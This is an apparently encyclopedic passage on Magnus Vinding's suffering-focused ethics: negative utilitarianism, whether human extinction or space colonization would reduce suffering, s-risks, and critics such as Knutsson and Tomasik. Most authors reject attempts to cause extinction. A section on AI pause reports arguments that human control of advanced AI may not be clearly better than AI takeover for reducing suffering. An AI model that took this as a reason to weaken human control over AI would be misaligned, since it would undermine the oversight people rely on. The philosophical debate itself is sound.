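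The critic adds that a species evolving on Earth would need millions of years to catch up, so it could reach less of the universe. No good evidence shows whether aliens would be kinder than humans, who have extended moral concern to strangers and some animals but also invented factory farming. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make an exception for extinction caused by an AI system with the wrong goals, because the system would probably colonize space itself and might create many digital minds as tools. The critic tentatively suggests that such a system would cause slightly less suffering than humans would.

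Another argument concerns *R*. The universe may already contain vast numbers of beings that matter morally, and future people could help them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with what they call wild guesses:

- There is a 20 percent chance that the universe is full of such beings.
- If it is, future people will spend 25 percent of their altruistic resources on reducing what is bad in those beings' lives.
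- They will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on the opposite aims, such as cruelty for its own sake.

Resources spent on making things worse are 1/40 of altruistic resources, or about 2.5 percent. Resources spent on relief are 0.2 × 0.25, or about 5 percent. On these guesses, humanity relieves about twice as much suffering as it creates, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz call an upper bound.

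The critic accepts every figure except the ratio of 40 to 1, which the critic thinks should be 10 to 1 at most, because people can cause suffering while trying to do good. The values most likely to spread are those that favour more life, so future people might "help" aliens by greatly increasing their numbers. At 10 to 1, humanity would create about twice as much suffering as it relieved. The two amounts would be equal at about 20 to 1, and no evidence could settle whether the actual ratio will be higher or lower than that.

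A more serious problem is that the estimate includes only suffering that people cause on purpose, which leaves out side effects such as the suffering of chickens on factory farms. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge elsewhere in their article that some of the most discussed risks of vast future suffering are side effects, such as the suffering of sentient "tools" whose owners are indifferent to them. Even a modest amount of such suffering could outweigh the relief. The critic adds that a person in 1921 who predicted that moral progress would prevent any large increase in the suffering caused by humans would have been badly wrong.

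On the evidence so far, someone who gives happiness no weight should probably expect a spacefaring humanity to increase suffering, because it is easier to name ways humanity could create new victims than to name existing victims it could reach. But this is a weak judgement about a very distant future, and finding that life is common in the universe could reverse it.

### Improving the future or aiming for extinction

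Whether survival is good is a separate question from what people should work on. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen argues that even people who are sure survival is good need to know how good it is before deciding how much priority to give it. Similarly, someone who thinks survival is bad has to ask whether aiming for extinction would do more good than trying to improve the future.

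Suppose humanity survives with probability *q*, and that the future then contains an amount of suffering *S*. If humanity dies out, the future contains a smaller amount *E*. An altruist can try to lower *q* by a small amount *d*, or try to reduce *S* by a small fraction *e*. The expected reductions in suffering are:

- Aiming for extinction: *d*(*S* − *E*)
- Improving the future: *qeS*

Since *E* can't be negative, *S* − *E* is never more than *S*, so improving the future is at least as good as aiming for extinction whenever *qe* is at least as large as *d*. This condition doesn't depend on the size of *S*, so it holds whether colonization would spread suffering to a million planets or a trillion. Suppose, for illustration, that *q* is 0.8. An altruist who could reduce future suffering by one part in a billion should then prefer to do that unless she could lower humanity's chance of survival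 by more than 0.8 parts in a billion. If humanity's survival would reduce suffering, *S* is smaller than *E*, and aiming for extinction would increase suffering.

Nobody has measured *d* or *e*, but there are reasons to think *d* is close to zero. Persuading people not to have children won't end the species, and people who tried to end it by force would probably leave survivors. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that a catastrophe short of extinction could leave survivors with worse values, less ability to cooperate, and a rushed development of dangerous technology. The survivors' descendants could still colonize space, so the attempt might increase *S* without lowering *q* much. The Forum critic, who doubts that survival is good, also rejects any attempt to cause extinction. Such attempts would discredit the cause of reducing suffering, betray people with other values, and risk causing other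 catastrophes, and the people making them might be wrong about ethics.

The case for a larger *e* is less secure. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it is generally easier to prevent a disaster this century than to influence how people live millions of years from now. This comparison may not hold for an extinctionist, because nearly everyone supports preventing extinction and would oppose her. She would find more allies for a ban on seeding planets with life, which environmentalists and scientists who want to study untouched planets could also support. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that people with very suffering-focused views work on improving the future without making extinction risk their main concern.

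This leaves a negative utilitarian free to work neither for nor against extinction. Tomasik takes roughly this position in a passage that Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote. He once thought preventing global catastrophes might be good by negative utilitarian standards, because it would prevent mayhem and conflict. He later stopped supporting work on extinction risks other than those from advanced AI, because some of the catastrophes, such as a malicious use of biotechnology, had a significant chance of killing everyone. He advises negative utilitarians to choose projects that more clearly reduce suffering.

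## Vinding's later work on s-risks and the book's reception

By 2020, Vinding thought that settling space would probably increase suffering enormously, but he still told people not to aim for human extinction. These positions are compatible because most of his reasons concern the consequences of trying to cause extinction. A few years earlier, he had suggested a different target for antinatalists.

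### Antinatalism for universes

Vinding published *Suffering, Infinity, and Universe Anti-Natalism* on 1 December 2017. He writes that human antinatalism "may not even reduce suffering in expectation", and suggests that antinatalists oppose the creation of new universes instead of, or as well as, human procreation. A future civilization might learn to make universes, though he admits that this relies on debatable assumptions about physics. If one artificial universe gave rise to infinitely many others, it would lead to infinitely many cases of torture. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity, so even a remote chance of this would outweigh any finite amount of suffering in an expected-value calculation.

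Infinity also complicates such calculations. If the universe already contains infinite suffering, adding more leaves the total unchanged in standard arithmetic, so nothing anyone does seems to matter. Vinding imagines one person creating a universe full of suffering where nothing existed before, and another creating an identical universe beside one that already contains infinite suffering. Only the first act increases the total. He thinks the two acts are equally bad because they add the same suffering, so people should judge an act by what it adds. This rule is sensible, but it needs supplementing to compare two acts that would both add infinite suffering.

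People might also affect infinite suffering by influencing a civilization that lasts forever. Vinding thinks this is much less likely, and argues that if there is some risk of extinction every year, extinction becomes practically certain in the end. That doesn't follow if the risk falls fast enough. A civilization with a 1-in-4 chance of dying out in its first year, 1 in 8 in its second, 1 in 16 in its third and so on would have about a 58 percent chance of lasting forever. His better reason is that the stars will burn out and the expansion of space may eventually tear matter apart.

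These considerations don't settle whether a negative utilitarian should want humanity to survive. Extinction would stop humans from making universes, but if universes also form naturally, Vinding wonders whether a surviving civilization could slow their formation. He would limit the influence of expected-value reasoning on a decision, perhaps by capping it at 40 percent of the seats in an imaginary parliament of moral outlooks. He thinks people might agree more readily not to create universes than not to have children, since they are less attached to creating universes. That may be true, but research is about all anyone can do about new universes for now.

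### Why he still rejected extinction

In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding holds that preventing *extreme* suffering matters more than anything else, and he leaves open what else has value. This view differs from the negative utilitarianism in the subtitle of his 2015 essay. It allows that a world with a few headaches need not be worse than an empty one, though a world with torture might be. Vinding accepts that it would be right, in theory, to press a button that painlessly ended all sentient life if the only alternative were to let extreme suffering continue. He adds that it could be better still to press a button that removed the extreme suffering and let life go on, though Smart gave his ruler no such option.

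In practice, Vinding thinks nobody should try to end human civilization. One reason is that futures with humans may contain less extreme suffering than futures without them, for instance because a worse civilization might settle the region in their place. He cites his 2015 essay on this point, alongside work by Pearce, Tomasik and Knutsson.

Vinding considers the answer very uncertain, and sees this uncertainty as a strong reason not to try to end civilization. But uncertainty is equally a reason not to devote one's life to preventing extinction. It favours survival only because extinction would be hard to reverse, while survivors could keep studying the question. Settling space, however, might be just as hard to reverse.

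His other reasons apply even if survival is likely to increase suffering. He argues that trying to end all life on Earth would probably backfire and leave a less cooperative and less compassionate world. He also quotes an anonymous *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ*, which compares having no future, a decent future, and a terrible one. Suppose the decent future contains 10 units of suffering and the terrible one 10,000. Replacing the decent future with no future prevents 10 units, while replacing the terrible future with the decent one prevents 9,990.

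An extinctionist can reply that replacing the terrible future with no future saves 10,000, the most of any option. The comparison shows that extinction would achieve little more than improving the future would, but it doesn't show that improving the future is easier. To argue that it is, Vinding appeals to cooperation, since nearly everyone wants to avoid the worst futures and would resist an attempt to end humanity. He suspects that people overlook this partly because they prefer complete solutions. People are generally keener to help ten people out of twenty than ten out of a hundred.

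He therefore recommends a firm rule against trying to destroy the world, even for people whose only moral aim is to minimize suffering. If they treated it as a rule of thumb, their own interests could distort their calculations about when to break it. Knutsson explains that such a rule doesn't answer the philosophical objection, because a theory that recommends the rule for its effects still implies that breaking it would sometimes be right. The theory might even imply that certain people, such as a president, should be prepared to break it.

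### Space colonization and s-risks

An s-risk ("suffering risk") is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth. Vinding estimates that space could contain more than ten million times as much suffering as Earth could in the future. By that estimate, a 1-in-100,000 chance of that much suffering would count for as much as a hundred times the most suffering Earth's future could hold.

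He argues that the chance is not negligible, because it requires only that humans settle space on a large scale and care too little about suffering when they do. They could cause astronomical suffering in many unrelated ways, so the total risk may be substantial even if each scenario is unlikely. As evidence, he points to existing plans to settle Mars and to humanity's record, including factory farming. The Mars plans are weak evidence about whether humans will settle galaxies. Factory farming is better evidence, since it shows that people will cause suffering on a huge scale to get something else they want.

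Vinding concludes that space colonization is "probably very bad in expectation" for anyone who prioritizes reducing suffering. He also draws on the political scientist Daniel Deudney and the author Phil Torres, who expect colonization to lead to perpetual conflict. Deudney thinks it would make human extinction more likely too. Vinding points out that it could also increase expected suffering, even if the higher risk of extinction might tempt an extinctionist to support it.

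Even if most of the settlers were happy, a vast number might still suffer. Vinding imagines a population of 10³² in which 99.999999 percent live extremely happy lives. The remaining 10²⁴ live in extreme suffering, outnumbering everyone alive today by more than a hundred trillion to one. He calls the question of whether anything could justify this "the astronomical atrocity problem". A classical utilitarian can say that enough happiness does justify it, but Vinding points out that people often reach this answer by extrapolating from mild discomforts they found worthwhile. Such cases are weak evidence about whether one person's happiness can make up for another person's torture.

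Yet he warns against "a dogmatic opposition to space colonization". If colonization is unavoidable, it matters who does it, and campaigners who put off only the more compassionate settlers would leave space to the others. Visser's proposed ban on settling space would avoid this problem if it bound everyone, but would cause it if only conscientious countries obeyed.

His case against colonization doesn't revise the thesis of the 2015 book, which he still held in 2020, but it does weaken any hope that humanity's survival will reduce suffering overall. Someone who accepts his chapter on s-risks should probably expect survival to add suffering, unless another civilization would settle the region and do worse. His argument against aiming for extinction then depends mainly on the claim that doing so would backfire.

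Vinding has since shown more interest in other civilizations. In *Essays on UFOs and Related Conjectures*, he argues for taking seriously the hypothesis that extraterrestrials are already present around Earth. If they are, human extinction would not leave this part of space empty, and whether humans survive might not determine who controls it. Most readers will consider the hypothesis very unlikely, so it should not change their view of extinction much.

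### Promoting concern for suffering

Vinding recommends reducing s-risks through research, cooperation and promoting concern for suffering, which he admits is a "mundane mission". He prefers changing values to influencing particular technologies, since nobody knows which technologies will matter. His example is factory farming, which needed large farms, trucks and slaughterhouses. He doubts that working on any one of these would have prevented it as effectively as getting people to act on the concern for animals they already professed. His argument depends on no single technology mattering far more than the rest, which is less safe to assume about AI than about the technologies used in factory farming.

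For similar reasons, Vinding doesn't put Pearce's plan to abolish suffering first, although he thinks life without suffering is possible. He mentions Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher who appears unable to feel pain and reports never having felt anxious or depressed, yet has lived a normal life. But he thinks it could be dangerous to make humans unable to suffer while they have so much power over other animals. He cites a study in which adults who reported childhood trauma had more empathy than those who did not. This correlation doesn't show that the trauma caused the empathy, and Cameron is reportedly very kind. His stronger argument is that making very bad futures significantly less likely or less severe would, in expectation, achieve much more than abolishing suffering on Earth a century earlier.

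The Center for Reducing Suffering does the kind of research he recommends. In 2020 it published two of his essays on the idea that some suffering is so bad that no amount of milder suffering could be worse. It also hosts a collection of his work. *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Vinding, 2023) devotes the last of its three parts to practical questions about how best to reduce suffering.

Vinding's criticism of antinatalists became milder over the same period. The bibliography of his 2020 book lists a forthcoming piece called "Anti-Natalism and Reducing Suffering: A Consequentialist Critique of Human Anti-Natalism". The essay he published in February 2021 has nearly the same main title but the subtitle "A case of suspicious convergence". In it, he advises antinatalists to consider the worst ways the future could go wrong, for example through conflict, and to work on those risks directly.

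### Human control of AI

In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding (2024) applies this reasoning to proposals to halt the development of advanced AI until safety research catches up. Many supporters of a pause fear that humans will lose control of AI and die out. Vinding objects that they often treat human control as good and its loss as bad, even though humans in control might also cause astronomical suffering. He cites Tomasik, who gives a 52 percent probability that human-controlled artificial general intelligence would lead to less expected suffering than an uncontrolled one.

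That estimate gives the probability that human control is better, but not how much better or worse it might be. Someone could accept the estimate and still think human control matters a great deal, if it would do far more good when it helps than harm when it doesn't. But the estimate undermines the assumption that keeping humans in charge is obviously good for reducing suffering.

Vinding does not oppose campaigning for a pause, but he thinks it uncertain whether any realistic pause would help, and expects work aimed directly at the worst outcomes to do more good. He considers preventing horrific human-controlled futures about as urgent as preventing horrific AI-controlled ones. These views fall far short of confidence that a surviving humanity will reduce suffering, but they don't support extinction either, since an AI system that displaced humanity could itself cause astronomical suffering.

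### If nobody can foresee the long run

All these arguments assume that people can at least roughly guess how their actions will affect the distant future. In June and August 2025, Vinding published two essays on what would follow if they could not, a premise philosophers call long-term cluelessness. He is sceptical of it but argues that even people who accept it have reason to reduce suffering.

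In the June essay, he imagines someone who has 95 percent confidence in a view on which all consequences count, however distant, and 5 percent in a view on which only the consequences that people can realistically assess count. If nobody can tell which actions are best over all time, the first view gives no reason to choose one action over another. The second still does, so this person has reason to follow it in every decision, despite having little confidence in it.

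He illustrates the narrower view with two simple models. If *N*(*t*) is the population in year *t* and *r* is a discount rate, the weight of that year is

*N*(*t*) × *e*^(−*rt*)

The discount eventually outpaces steady population growth. In his first model, the population grows linearly, and 99 percent of the value that people can influence lies within the next 700 years. In the second, the population grows with the cube of time, as it might if humans spread through space in all directions, and nearly all of that value lies within 10,000 years. These periods depend on the discount rates he picked, and he offers the models only as illustrations.

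A 700-year limit would remove most of the considerations in the debate about extinction. It would give little weight to the hundreds of millions of years of wild-animal suffering that might follow human extinction, or to the settlement of distant galaxies. The comparison would depend on the suffering that extinction itself caused and on a few centuries of human and animal lives.

*A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, the August essay, focuses on character instead of consequences. Vinding describes a general who could stop his soldiers from torturing people but has no idea how this would affect the distant future. A compassionate person would stop them anyway. He thinks virtue can also be a reason to be effective, since it seems more compassionate to save 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive than to save 10.

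Compassion and integrity would presumably also keep most people from using Smart's weapon. But Vinding suggests relying on virtue when other moral views give no guidance. Negative utilitarianism gives very clear guidance in Smart's case, because Smart stipulated what the weapon would do. So virtue would restrain the ruler only if it could sometimes override the aim of minimizing suffering.

Vinding's next book, *Compassionate Purpose*, came out in May 2026. He describes it as the personal part of a three-book series, after *Suffering-Focused Ethics* on moral foundations and *Reasoned Politics* on institutions.

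### Knutsson's comparison of two utilitarianisms

The 2015 book has attracted few reviews, and its clearest academic use is a citation in Knutsson's 2019 paper in the journal *Inquiry*. Knutsson argues that the world destruction argument gives no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism. Traditional utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of happiness minus suffering, so their theory also implies that killing everyone could be right.

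Suppose the future would otherwise contain 100 units of happiness and 60 of suffering. Someone could painlessly kill everyone and replace them with beings who would have 300 units of happiness and 200 of suffering. Traditional utilitarianism favours the killing because happiness minus suffering would rise from 40 to 100. Negative utilitarianism forbids it because suffering would rise from 60 to 200.

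Knutsson also compares two paradises. In one, a little suffering remains, and negative utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill everyone painlessly to prevent it. In the other, nobody suffers, but someone could kill all the inhabitants and replace them with slightly happier ones, and traditional utilitarianism implies that it would be right to do so. Negative utilitarianism would not require this killing, but it would not forbid it either if nobody suffered as a result.

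He finds the traditional utilitarian's killings harder to accept, because killing to prevent something terrible, as when a vet puts down an injured animal, seems less objectionable than killing to create more happiness. He also doubts that any experience is positive, and says his own greatest successes mainly brought relief. Few traditional utilitarians will agree, but his comparison of the paradises doesn't depend on this doubt. His conclusion is persuasive, but like Vinding's similar reply to Ord, it has no force against critics who reject both theories.

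Knutsson cites Vinding's book for its point about wild animals when he considers whether killing everyone could ever be the best option in real life. He also lists considerations on the other side, such as the suffering that humans might spread through space. He tentatively concludes that killing everyone is about equally likely to become the best option on either theory.

### Responses from antinatalists

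In 2020, Vinding discussed his views with Inmendham, the creator of efilism, on the tenth episode of The Exploring Antinatalism Podcast. Efilism, named after "life" spelled backwards, extends antinatalism to all sentient life. Efilists agree with Vinding that human extinction would leave most suffering in place, but they disagree with him about whether ending all sentient life should be the goal. The host mentioned the 2015 book, among others, when introducing Vinding, and the episode's notes include four links on s-risks that Vinding supplied.

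Replies to the book from antinatalists are hard to find. The closest is Tomasik's essay for antinatalists, published on Reducing Suffering. It is not about the book but makes some of the same criticisms from a friendlier position, since Tomasik strongly supports the antinatalist movement because it promotes concern about suffering.

Vinding's later work has received more attention. His 2022 critique of the philosopher William MacAskill's argument for creating happy people drew 117 comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, and his announcement of *Suffering-Focused Ethics* drew 20. His writing on wild animals has had some influence among antinatalists, notably on Raal.
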